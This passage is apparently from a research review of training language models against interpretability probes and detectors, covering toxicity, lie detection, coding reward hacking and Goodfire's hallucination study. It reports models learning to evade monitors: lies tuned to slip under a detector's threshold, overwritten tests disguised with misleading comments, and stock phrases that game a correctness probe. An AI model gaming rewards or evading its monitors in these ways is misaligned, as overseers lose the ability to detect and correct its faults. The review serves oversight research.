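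Drift can raise or lower readings, so it can cause false alarms as well as false passes, whereas a penalty on the score pushes readings down. But training can also lower a reading systematically even when the reading isn't part of the loss. When Grant and colleagues added the "evil" vector during fine-tuning, training compensated by pushing the model's own activations the other way. If a probe is kept out of training, the model isn't rewarded for fooling it, but the probe still needs checking afterwards.

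### Conditions that favour a real fix

For a reward penalty, a short calculation shows when honest work pays better than cheating. Suppose passing the tests earns *R* points, an honest attempt passes with probability *q*, and the developer subtracts *c* points whenever the detector fires. The detector flags a share *r* of cheats and a share *f* of honest attempts. Cheating earns *R* − *rc* on average and an honest attempt earns *qR* − *fc*, so honesty pays better when

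**(r − f) c > (1 − q) R**

In Wong and colleagues' coding task, passing the tests earned 3 points and the model solved about 35% of problems honestly, so cheating that always passes would raise its expected reward by about 1.95 points. With a detector that is right 90% of the time on both honest and cheating solutions, and a 3-point penalty for flagged solutions, cheating also raises the expected penalty by 2.4 points, so honesty scores higher. If the model finds a way of cheating that the detector catches only 70% of the time, the added penalty falls to 1.8 points and cheating scores higher.

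Making an honest solution easier to find raises *q*. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to training reduced cheating, whether or not they used a monitor. Prasad and colleagues suggest that their model improved because correcting its mistakes was easier to learn than evading the probe, though they warn that more optimisation might change this.

A sensitive detector raises *r*, but *r* has to stay high for the texts the model learns to write. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors whose errors were random, which left no pattern for the model to exploit. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat real probes and judges that had been at least as accurate before training. A detector's accuracy on the original model is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward.

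Raising the penalty *c* strengthens the incentive to be honest, but also the incentive to avoid detection. If a disguised cheat has a lower chance of detection, *r′*, its expected reward is (*r* − *r′*)*c* higher than that of an open one. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that frequent or large penalties suppressed cheating better but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor. Yeung and Ramaswamy limited the risk by multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check of the answer, so a wrong answer received almost no reward, however high its probe score. This requires an exact check, and developers often use probes because they don't have one.

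Developers can also penalise the model for straying from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the same text. If β is the strength of this penalty, the ideal outcome of training is

**π(y) ∝ π_original(y) × exp(R(y) / β)**

Suppose the original model was 1,000 times as likely to write a particular honest solution as a particular disguised cheat. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the cheat becomes more likely than the honest solution only if its reward is higher by more than 0.69 (0.1 × ln 1,000). Without the penalty, any higher reward is enough in the long run. The penalty changes which outcome is best, so it partly answers the objection that a slow optimiser eventually reaches the same result.

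But a KL penalty compares only text, so when a probe's score is in the loss, the penalty doesn't stop the model from changing its internal encoding while its text stays the same. Lambert adds that KL penalties have become less common in reinforcement learning for reasoning, where many developers now leave them out.

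## Detectors measured before and after training

In experiments on small language models, some detectors helped to reduce a fault and still worked afterwards, while others gave good scores to models whose fault remained or had worsened. Some researchers have directly rewarded models for evading a monitor and found that models can learn to do it. The experiments below are closer to a developer's situation because the researchers were trying to remove the fault.

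### Toxicity probes in preference training

Wehner and Fritz used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, without alignment training, because the chat version rarely produces toxic text. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labeled the responses for toxicity. They trained each probe on 500 labeled responses, using the activations at one layer averaged over the whole response.

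For preference training, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt. A detector scored them, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring response to the highest-scoring one. The detector was the text classifier in one run, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third. Afterwards, Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 new prompts and calculated the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in DPO training, two *held-out* probes not used in it, and two *refitted* probes trained on the new model's activations.

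| Detector that ranked the responses | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | | | |
| Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes did worst after the one training run that hadn't used a probe. If training against probes were the main reason they get worse, they should have done best after that run.

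Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO tends to preserve the features a probe uses because it must distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one, and when a probe has ranked the pair, they differ in those features. This may be right, but the probe ran only once, on the original model's responses, before DPO began. The DPO loss doesn't include the activations of the model being trained, so any pressure to preserve them would have to be indirect. The loss also put no direct pressure on the model to change its encoding, which is a simpler explanation for why the probes still worked after training. It doesn't explain the poor result with the classifier.

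The poor result may come partly from the labels. The text classifier labelled the responses that the probes learned from, ranked the pairs in one of the runs, and judged toxicity in all of them. In the run where it ranked the pairs, training favoured whatever the classifier scores as harmless, including toxic responses it misses. A larger share of its labels on the new model's responses could then be wrong. A probe that still detected toxicity correctly would disagree with those labels, and its AUC would fall. The classifier's 11% probably also makes that run look better than it should compared with the other two, because the same classifier guided the fix.

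Much of this could also be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and warn that the results are noisy. With 100 test prompts, the three toxicity rates are statistically indistinguishable, and even the fall from 23% to 14% is only about 1.6 standard errors. If the AUCs also came from 100 responses, 11 of them toxic, the AUC of 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it doesn't differ reliably from 0.938. The gap between the refitted probes, 0.770 against 0.992, is about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance in the test set, but a second training run might still have given a different result.

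The refitted probes did worse than the held-out ones after classifier training, which is also odd because refitting should help if the encoding has moved. A shortage of toxic examples might explain this, since 500 responses at a rate of 11% include only about 55. But it can't fully explain it, because the ten-probe run would have supplied only about 75 and its refitted probes were nearly perfect.

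The authors' main reservation is that a high AUC can't tell them whether DPO removed toxic processing from the model or left it in place and only kept it out of the model's responses. The AUC shows that the probes rank the remaining toxic responses above the harmless ones, but not whether harmless responses now carry more of the toxic signal than harmless responses did before training. Comparing the average probe score of harmless responses before and after training would be a first test, though ordinary representation drift could also move that average.

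### The same probes in the loss

Wehner and Fritz also included the probes in the training loss, so that the gradient could act on the encoding directly. Fine-tuning the model on 10,000 toxic comments raised its share of toxic responses from 22% to 38%. With a probe penalty, the share rose to 35%, whether they used one probe or rotated through ten.

Without the penalty, the training probes had an AUC of 0.974. With a penalty from one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942, while the held-out probes scored 0.947 and the refitted ones 0.973. As one would expect, the penalised probe's AUC fell the most and refitting recovered almost all of the loss, but these changes are only about 0.03 and come from a single run.

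Wehner and Fritz think training lowered all the scores without changing their order much, and that a lower threshold would restore most of the accuracy. If so, a developer who kept the old threshold could have missed many more toxic responses than you would expect from these AUCs.

This is a weak test of how training against a probe affects it, because the penalty hardly worked. Three fewer toxic responses in 100 could be chance, and raising the penalty's weight from 1 to as much as 1,000 gave toxicity rates from 32% to 42%, depending on how the ten probes were combined. One likely reason is that the probes were trained on the model's own responses, while the penalty was computed from activations averaged over batches of human-written comments. The penalty may have changed how the model processes a toxic comment more than how it replies to one.

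### Lie detectors and lies that go unnoticed

In both of Wehner and Fritz's set-ups, the model learned from texts fixed in advance. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning, where the model can try new texts and learn which score well.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. According to the assistant's instructions, it showed unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this and the deceptive one denies it. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5% of the examples.

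The experiment simulated a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a convincing lie to an awkward truth, and expensive reviewers, who check only the answers that the detector flags. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. These values determined which answer in each pair the simulated reviewers preferred. Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences, using either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model, and had GPT-4o judge whether the new answers were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

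With reinforcement learning, how often the trained model lied depended sharply on the detector's recall. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector had 95% recall, and in 93% when it had 57% recall. The jump came at a recall of around 70–75%, below which more than 85% of answers were lies. Models trained with DPO showed no such jump, and lied in less than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall and in 15% with a detector of 82% recall.

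A short calculation shows that the deceptive models must have learned which lies get through. If the detector catches a lie with probability *r*, lying earns on average

**2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r**

and the truth earns 1, so lying pays only if *r* is below one third. At a recall of 57%, a typical lie from the dataset would earn 0.29 and honesty would win easily. The model lied anyway, and almost all of its answers scored below the detector's threshold. Its lies were not typical ones, and the recall measured before training no longer applied to them.

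DPO gives a model much less opportunity to find such lies. The model trains on one pair of pre-written answers per question and gets no feedback on how its own wording would have scored. Cundy and Gleave found that the DPO models lied at roughly the rate at which the reviewers preferred lies, as if the models had learned the general preference but not how to tailor their answers to the detector.

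The detector still scored many of the deceptive models' lies well above truthful answers, though below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations, so the evasion they measured came from changes in the text the trained models wrote. Their experiment can't show whether those models also changed their internal encoding.

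The KL penalty, which discourages a model from straying from its starting point, mattered much more when the detector's recall was about 70% than when it was about 91%. At 70% recall, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight was below 0.05, and strengthening the penalty brought deception down towards zero. At the lowest weight, 0.001, the answers had collapsed into a single template that began with a note of caution and went on to "initial reports".

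This protection depends on the starting model. A strong KL penalty made the models honest because it kept them close to a starting model that mostly told the truth. If the starting model already lies, the same penalty would keep the trained model close to that behavior, so the finding applies better to preventing a fault than to removing one.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger models and more varied data. With a detector that had 99% recall, undetected deception fell from 34% in models with 1 billion parameters to 14% in models with 405 billion. They could also drop the expensive reviewers from the fine-tuning stage without a statistically significant rise in deception. The decline with size is encouraging, since Cundy and Gleave had found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion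 parameters. But 14% is still high. If the detector had kept its 99% recall, at most 1% of answers could have been undetected lies, even if the model always lied.

### Reward hacking, with three runs and then ten

Wong and colleagues introduced their coding task, in which a model can overwrite the tests that check its code, in *Steering RL Training* (December 2025). In that paper, penalizing the model whenever a probe fired seemed to solve the problem. Without any intervention, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on 79% of test problems. With the penalty, it did not learn to cheat in any of three training runs, and no run contained more than three successful cheats.

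The probe was right about only 80% of responses during these runs, yet it did better than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, which failed to prevent cheating in one of three runs. The researchers wondered whether the probe was picking up early signs of cheating. But the 80% figure is misleading, because each run produced about 51,000 responses and at most three successful cheats. The figure almost entirely reflects how the probe treated responses that weren't cheating, roughly one in five of which it wrongly flagged, and it provides almost no information about the probe's recall. With only three runs per detector, the probe's zero failures are also not reliably better than the simulated detector's one.

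Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them worked less well. The model ended up cheating in one of three runs with the probe and in two of three with a language model as the judge. In the failed probe run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of each batch. This left few responses to learn from, and the cheating responses that the probe had missed came to dominate them.

In the runs where the model started cheating, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training, across all types of detector. In one of these runs, the model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge performed badly. In the probe's failed run, the model's later code had more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The researchers treat these findings as suggestive because so few runs failed.

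The larger study by Wong and colleagues in November 2026 used ten seeds and 400 steps, up from three seeds and 200 steps. This time most runs with a probe penalty ended in cheating. With more seeds and longer training, cheating was more likely to appear, but the probe had also changed. In 2025 the researchers had trained the probe on cheats from the coding task, where it reached an AUC of 0.99. The main 2026 probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception. On cheats from the coding task, it had an AUC of 0.84, a recall of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6%.

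Honest work yields more expected reward than cheating when (*r* − *f*)*c* > (1 − *q*)*R*, as explained earlier. With the unrelated probe and a penalty of 3 points, cheating raises the expected penalty by about 1.2 points (0.414 × 3), well below the 1.95 points it gains, so the model could benefit from cheating without evading the probe. A probe that Wong and colleagues fitted to cheats from the task had a recall of 92% and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, which raises the expected penalty for cheating by 2.6 points. That probe did suppress cheating, although they tested it on a somewhat easier set of problems.

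Suppressing the fault also weakened the probe. On text from the trained models, the task-specific probe scored 0.32 lower when applied to the trained model's activations than to the original's. The gap was 0.24 for the unrelated probe. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them left no such gap, though models still learned cheats that the probe missed. With penalties, the gap was also zero in repeats of the three training runs that had supplied the task-specific probe's examples. Developers can hardly rely on this in practice, because they would have to complete a run, fit a probe to its faults and then start the same run again.

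Much of the shift under a penalty may come from learning to write the cheats. Another researcher ran the probe on a fixed set of cheating transcripts. Its score fell by 0.17 in models trained without a probe penalty and by 0.25 in models trained with one. It fell by 0.27 after ordinary fine-tuning on texts from the penalised models, with no detector involved. If this result holds up, the penalty damaged the probe mainly by changing which cheats the model wrote. The penalised models' texts were sneakier, and models trained on them were also more willing to endorse overwriting tests when asked.

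Wong and colleagues saw a similar effect with language models as judges. Training against one judge cut its accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in that training by 30–34%. This supports the earlier concern that a disguise in the text can work on several detectors at once.

In two further tasks, the researchers lowered the detectors' thresholds, added easier examples and, when the detector was a probe, discarded the responses it flagged. On medical questions, these changes reduced sycophancy to about the level of a model trained without any reward for it. On biographies, where the reward favoured detail over accuracy, they hardly helped. The hallucination probe had caught 68% of faulty biographies in its test data, but it caught only about 30% of those that appeared in training. Using a stronger language model as the judge suppressed the fault almost completely.

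### A correctness probe as the whole reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy's Stanford course project used a probe's score as the entire reward, whereas the detectors described so far supplied only part of it, alongside rewards for things like passing tests or telling users what they like to hear. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is very small. It had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on three or four given numbers, using each one once. The probe used the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct.

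The probe's average score and an exact checker's score both rose slightly for about the first 20 steps, then diverged. By step 100, the probe's average had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while the checker's had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32, the 25-point loss that the project reports. On separate problems, the share of first answers that were correct fell from 55% to 24%. In a second run, which began with a weaker model, the two scores diverged almost immediately.

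An example from the second run shows the stylistic habits that replaced arithmetic. Asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model that started the first run, which the researchers had trained with the exact checker as its reward, wrote 97 − 46 + 11. The model at the end of the second run said it would analyse the problem step by step and gave (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me" and "step by step". The share of responses with at least three kinds rose from 15% to 100%. Before training, responses that used more of them were more likely to be correct (a correlation of 0.32), which is presumably why the probe came to rely on them. After training, the correlation was 0.03.

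The researchers ran the probe on a reference copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest version at each round, so it wasn't frozen in the sense used earlier. The encoding could have changed along with the text, but the stock phrases suggest that most of the effect came from the text.

The same probe was useful as long as the model didn't train on its score. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Picking among answers doesn't change the model, so it still writes the kinds of answers the researchers fitted the probe on.

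### What could explain the conflict

| Experiment | How the detector entered training | Who judged the fault | The fault afterwards | The detector afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | Ranked the original model's responses once | Text classifier | Toxicity 14–15%, from 23% | Held-out AUC 0.94–0.99 |
| Wehner and Fritz, loss | Score in the loss | Text classifier | Toxicity 35%, against 38% without the penalty | Training-probe AUC 0.94–0.96 |
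| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Influenced labels on fixed pairs | GPT-4o | Lies in under 25% of answers | Raised scores, with many false alarms at a lower threshold |
| Cundy and Gleave, reinforcement learning | Influenced labels for a reward model | GPT-4o | Lies in 8% of answers at 95% recall, 93% at 57% recall | In the deceptive model, missed almost all lies at the old threshold |
| *Steering RL Training* | Task-specific probe, penalty in the reward | The real tests | No cheating in 3 runs | Right on 80% of responses, nearly all of them sound |
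| Wong and colleagues | Unrelated probe, penalty in the reward | The real tests | Cheating in most of 10 runs | Score 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Score as the whole reward | Exact checker | Checker's score 0.32, from 0.57 | Average score of 0.99, mostly for wrong answers |

The best-supported explanation for the different results is that only some of the models could try out their own texts against the detector during training. Cundy and Gleave compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same questions, detectors and preferences, and only reinforcement learning produced models that lied most of the time. This would also explain why Wehner and Fritz's probes kept working so well in preference training. Trying out texts against the detector isn't enough to cause failure by itself, since reinforcement learning with a sensitive lie detector produced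 honest models.

The next factor is the detector's recall on the fault in question, which Cundy and Gleave varied directly. It is also the most obvious difference between the two probes on the coding task. But recall can't explain the arithmetic result, because that probe separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly before training and still did more harm than any other detector here. This was probably because nothing else in the reward depended on being correct, and better arithmetic was much harder to learn than a few stock phrases.

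The columns for the detector's condition can't be compared directly, because a detector can look fine on one measure (AUC on the new model, the count of lies below an old threshold or the shift in average score) and bad on another. Cundy and Gleave's deceptive model comes closest to showing how informative a clean reading is. At the old threshold, both it and their honest model would pass a check with their detector, so a pass would have a strength of about 1 and do little to distinguish them. Nobody has reported the strength of a pass for Wehner and Fritz's probes, and their high AUCs are compatible with either a strong check or a weak one.

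Most of these experiments also began with a model that seldom had the fault, and the aim was to keep it that way. For example, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of responses before training on the coding task. Only Wehner and Fritz's preference runs were meant to remove a substantial fault the model already had, and their results are based on one seed and about a dozen toxic responses each.

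## A case in full: hallucination probes used as a reward

Goodfire's hallucination study is one of the most detailed public cases of probes that guide a fix and then help check it. Prasad and colleagues used probes to find false claims in a model's answers, reward the model for correcting them, and choose the best corrections after training. The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's 12-billion-parameter chat model. The main result was a 58% fall in hallucinations.

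### Four probes and five million claims

The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma for detailed answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini picked out about five million verifiable claims, roughly 65 per answer, and checked each one twice by searching the web. A claim counted as undecided if the two verdicts differed. Overall, 65% of the claims were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% were undecided. Prasad and colleagues counted the unsupported claims as hallucinations.

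The researchers then showed Gemma each unsupported claim, said that a grader had flagged it, and asked Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Gemma tried to correct 48% of the claims, but Gemini judged only 15% of those corrections successful. Gemma retracted 13% of the claims, and 69% of those retractions succeeded. Correcting a claim is harder than retracting it because the model must supply the right fact as well as identify the mistake.

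The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations. Two form the monitor, with one marking where each claim begins and ends and the other estimating whether the claim is a hallucination. The other two supply the reward, one by grading retractions and the other by grading corrections. All four are small networks that combine activations from many tokens, so they can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. The probe that classifies claims had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data.

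### Rewarding the corrections

In each round of training, the model wrote answers and the monitor flagged suspicious claims. The model then wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and one of the reward probes scored each response from the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The original Gemma also judged the text of each response, and illegible or vague responses received no reward or a small penalty. Responses that stood by the flagged claim also received no reward.

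Training ran for 360 steps with 32,768 responses per step, or about 12 million responses, compared with about 100,000 in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. If one response in 10,000 had fooled the probes, there would have been about 1,200 such responses. The study is therefore a fairly demanding test of whether a model learns to evade a probe through its text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check the same responses would have cost at least $344,000 in web searches.

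The model did find an easy way to earn reward early in training. By step 60 it was dealing successfully with 53% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, about the same share as at the end of training, but almost entirely by retracting them. It corrected only 2.6%, down from 4.2% before training. Prasad and colleagues had anticipated this, so they rewarded retractions less than corrections and adjusted the reward during training to aim for three corrections to every two retractions. By step 360 the model corrected 17% of the caught hallucinations and retracted 36%.

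Two simpler approaches failed in earlier versions of the project. A model trained on Gemma's own written grades, instead of the probes' scores, hallucinated more. Fine-tuning Gemma directly on the data used to train the correction probe improved its rate of successful corrections by only 2–4%.

### Where the 58% comes from

The 58% figure is for a system in which the probes keep running after training. The monitor looks for hallucinations while the trained model writes an answer. When it flags one, the model writes 32 possible responses. The system takes a majority vote on whether to correct or retract the claim, then uses a reward probe to choose the best response of that kind. The chosen response is inserted directly after the flagged claim, and the model continues its answer. For example, after stating that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series, the model added that the real number was seven.

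Averages over three random seeds show what each part contributes:

| Set-up | Hallucinations per answer | Caught by the monitor | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no corrections inserted | 17.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 62% |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 61% |
| Untrained model, corrections inserted | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted (best of 32) | 9.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 56% |

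Training alone lowered the number of hallucinations from 17.5 to 15.8, which accounts for the 10 points that come from the model itself. The training did not reward the model for hallucinating less in the first place, so this was a side effect of learning to correct mistakes. Inserting corrections lowered the number further to 9.6, another 35 points, because the model wrote more accurately after it had corrected itself. Shorter answers may explain part of this second drop, but the number of claims fell by only 7%, from about 63 to 59, while hallucinations fell by 39%.

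The last 13 points come from the corrections themselves. In an average answer, they fixed 3.1 of the remaining 9.6 hallucinations but spoiled 0.9 true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Counting each spoiled claim as a hallucination leaves 7.4, which is 58% fewer than the original 17.5.

Much of the improvement needed no training. The untrained model, with the same monitor and its own corrections inserted, had 31% fewer hallucinations. It wrote only one response per flagged claim, so it should be compared with the trained model writing one response, which had 57% fewer. Training added about 26 points, and choosing the best of 32 responses added one more, which is within the noise. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, credits the whole 58% reduction to using interpretability to guide training. A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would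 get the 10% reduction.

The model also came to depend on the monitor's judgment. Before training, it stood by 29–44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, and after training it almost never did. This is what one would expect from a reward that paid nothing for standing by a claim. If the monitor flags a hallucination, the trained model deals with it successfully about 58% of the time, and if the monitor flags a true claim, the model nearly always spoils it. With precision *P*, the corrections do more good than harm only when

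**0.58 P > 1 − P**

or when precision is above 63%. The monitor's precision was 85%, which leaves a reasonable margin on these questions, but a monitor that raised more false alarms on another subject could make the answers worse. Corrections can also derail an answer. In one, the model wrongly denied knowing of a real court case that the user had asked about, and then kept retracting its own statements about it. Answers broke down in this way about 3% of the time.

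### What the probes could still read

At test time, the monitor read the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, so its accuracy shows whether it still worked after the model was trained. Its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.56 in answers with inserted corrections, compared with 0.88 and 0.61 without them.

The table suggests that the recall of 56% is not a sign of damage from training. In answers without corrections, recall was 62% before training and 61% after. It fell to 56% only when the text included the trained model's corrections, and the untrained model's corrections caused no such drop. The most likely explanation is that the fix worked somewhat better on the kinds of hallucination the monitor detects. Training alone led to 12% fewer of the hallucinations that the monitor catches and 6.5% fewer of those it misses.

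This bias was small. A developer who counted only the hallucinations the monitor caught would have reported a 51% fall after training with corrections inserted, compared with 45% by Gemini's count. (Neither figure includes the effect of the corrections on the claims they address.)

By a rough measure from the same data, the lack of a flag was never strong evidence that a claim was sound, but training hardly weakened it. Before training, the monitor left about 97% of sound claims and 38% of hallucinations unflagged, so a sound claim was about 2.6 times as likely as a hallucination to go unflagged. That ratio was 2.5 after training and 2.2 with corrections inserted.

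Prasad and colleagues expected the monitor to keep working because its scores weren't part of the reward, so the model was never trained for or against them. That is probably one reason it did. But the monitor wasn't fully held out, because it was used to choose the claims the model practised on, and its labels came from the same source as the reward probes' labels.

The reward probes had a harder test, since the model had trained on their scores. Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one, once by reading the trained model's activations and once by reading the original model's. Gemini judged 55% of the chosen responses successful in both cases. The researchers describe this as a test on a single seed, but their full results list three seeds, with similar results for each.

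That test was not very sensitive to damage. A single response from the trained model succeeded 52% of the time, so even a probe that had lost all its information might have lowered the result by only about three points. The rate of full corrections is a more sensitive measure. Choosing among 32 responses raised that rate from 17% to 23% with either set of activations. The probes therefore probably kept some of their ability to rank responses, though part of the gain may come from the majority vote. The test also compares only rankings, so it would miss a uniform fall in the scores.

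Before training, choosing the best of 32 raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. After training, the gain was only three points, presumably because the model had already learned most of what it could from the probes. The trained model still mishandled 45% of the hallucinations that the monitor caught, and choosing by probe score reduced that share only slightly. So the reward probes were still readable after training but less useful for improving the model.

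The experiment shows that learning to correct claims was easier than learning to write text that evades the probes. In Goodfire's account of the study, Prasad and colleagues go further and say that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show this, because the frozen copy meant that a change in representation would have earned no reward. They fairly call the result on the reward probes "only a first data point" for the idea that interpretability can guide training and remain useful for evaluation.

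### If Gemini is wrong

Nearly all of these figures depend on Gemini, which labelled the probes' training data and later graded the results using the same prompts and search tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked more than 500 random examples by hand with their own web searches, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

| Check | Result | Do the probes affect it? | Does Gemini affect it? |
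|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, no corrections inserted | 10% fewer | No | Yes |
| Corrections of caught hallucinations | 58% successful | Yes, they choose the claims and the responses | Yes |
| Monitor on the trained model | Precision 0.85, recall 0.56 | Yes, they are under test | Yes, it supplies the labels |
| Reward probes on two sets of activations | 55% successful with either | Yes, they are under test | Yes |
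| Number of claims per answer | 63.4, from 63.6 | No | It finds the claims but need not judge them |
| Preference between whole answers | 50.9% for the trained model | No | Yes |
| Ten standard benchmarks | Within a point, except for a two-point fall on MMLU | No | No |

Random mistakes by Gemini matter little with this many claims. Verifying each claim twice removes some of them, but it can't remove a systematic error that appears both times. Whether a systematic error matters depends on whether it affects the two models equally. Suppose an answer contains *N* claims, of which *H* are false, and Gemini wrongly rejects a share *a* of the true claims and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the false ones. Then

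**measured hallucinations = aN + (1 − a − b)H**

If Gemini's error rates *a* and *b* are the same for both models, the measured percentage fall is never larger than the true one. For example, if Gemini wrongly rejects 10% of true claims and accepts no false ones, the trained model's measured fall of 10% corresponds to a true fall of about 16%. A grader that is too strict or too lenient would therefore not change the direction of the result.

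The result may not hold if training makes the model's false claims harder for Gemini to recognise, which would raise *b*. The reward encourages this, because the reward probes learned to predict Gemini's grades, including any mistakes in them. Gemini's final grades can't reveal those mistakes because they would probably contain them too. If just under two false claims per answer, out of 63, had changed into a form that Gemini accepts or leaves undecided, that alone would account for the fall in hallucinations from 17.5 to 15.8.

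A published example shows what that form could look like. The model had cited a 2010 study by "Weinberg et al." on cancer cells. Its correction stated that no such study existed and that the link in question "is generally understood through numerous studies". Gemini graded this as fixed. The correction removed a false citation, but it also replaced a specific claim with one that is much harder to get wrong. If the grader rewards vagueness and the probes have learned to match its grades, training could make the model sound more careful without improving its knowledge.

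The rewarded text is the most exposed to this problem, so the 13 points from the corrections are the least certain part of the headline result. The fall in hallucinations elsewhere in the answers is more reliable, because training did not reward that text directly. The monitor's precision and recall are valid only as measures of its agreement with Gemini.

Two other results hold even if Gemini's verdicts contain a systematic error. When the trained model answered without inserted corrections, it didn't improve simply by making fewer claims, although counting claims wouldn't reveal a shift to vaguer ones. The model also kept its general abilities, as measured by benchmarks with answer keys. Neither result measures hallucination. The preference test comes closer, because Gemini was asked to consider accuracy. Its preferences split almost evenly, which means that the trained model's improvement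 was too small to show in a comparison of about 1,000 pairs of whole answers.

People could settle much of this by checking claims by hand. If Gemini's rates are right, comparing about 110 claims from the untrained model with 110 from the full system would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Detecting the 10% fall in the trained model alone would take about 4,100 claims from each model. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the numbers needed would be somewhat higher. Outsiders could start with the answers Goodfire has published from before and after training, though these cover only selected questions.

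### Replications and harder faults

Goodfire announced the only reported replication in 2026, saying it had reproduced the study on Silico, its commercial platform. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an agent in Silico that plans and runs experiments. A reproduction by the same company makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke or a programming error. If it again relied on Gemini for labels and grades, it did not test whether Gemini was right. No outside group appears to have published a replication with a different grader.

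The nearest independent evidence, Wong and colleagues' biography task, is less encouraging. Their hallucination probe hardly helped, but their reward favoured detail, so the model could earn more reward by inventing facts. In Goodfire's training, the model got no reward for keeping a false claim, and it could almost always say it wasn't sure. The two studies differ in other ways, but the competing reward for detail is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. Developers who train a model to be helpful or to complete tasks will usually have a competing reward as well.

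Lies are harder to label than hallucinations. A web search can show how many World Series Babe Ruth won, but it can't show that a model believes something other than what it said, which a developer has to know to label a lie. The developer could stage situations in which the model is known to be lying, but a probe trained on staged lies may miss the ones that arise in training. The lack of labels also makes it harder to confirm that a fix worked. In the hallucination study, people can in principle overrule Gemini by looking up the facts, but nobody has a comparable record of what a model believes.

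Goodfire's work on reward hacking, a fault closer to deception, is at an earlier stage. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts at three agent benchmarks by three leading open models. The researchers compared simple, artificial code examples to find an internal direction that accompanies reward hacking. They also built probes that catch cases missed by language models reading the reasoning. So far they have used these probes to detect the behaviour and are still researching how to prevent models from learning it.

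In their interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and Balsam presented the hallucination method as a proof of concept. Their result supports reusing a probe under favourable conditions. They had millions of labels from a stronger model, a frozen copy for computing the reward, an honest response that was easy to give, and no competing reward that encouraged hallucination. A developer dealing with deception would control only the use of a frozen copy.

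## Detectors refitted after training or kept out of it

If training changes how a model encodes a fault, a developer can fit a new probe to the changed model. Developers can also keep some detectors out of training and use only those to check the fix. Both approaches can work, but a new probe is weaker evidence than it seems, and a detector kept out of training can fail along with the one used in training.

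### What a refitted probe shows

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file that revealed the target. They penalised it using a probe that detects forbidden actions. When the gradient passed through the probe's score, cheating almost disappeared, but the probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% over 150 updates. New linear probes fitted to the trained model were 97–98% accurate.

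The new probes show that the model still represents the difference between forbidden and permitted actions in a linearly readable form. They don't show whether the model still cheats, which the researchers learned only by counting how often it opened the file.

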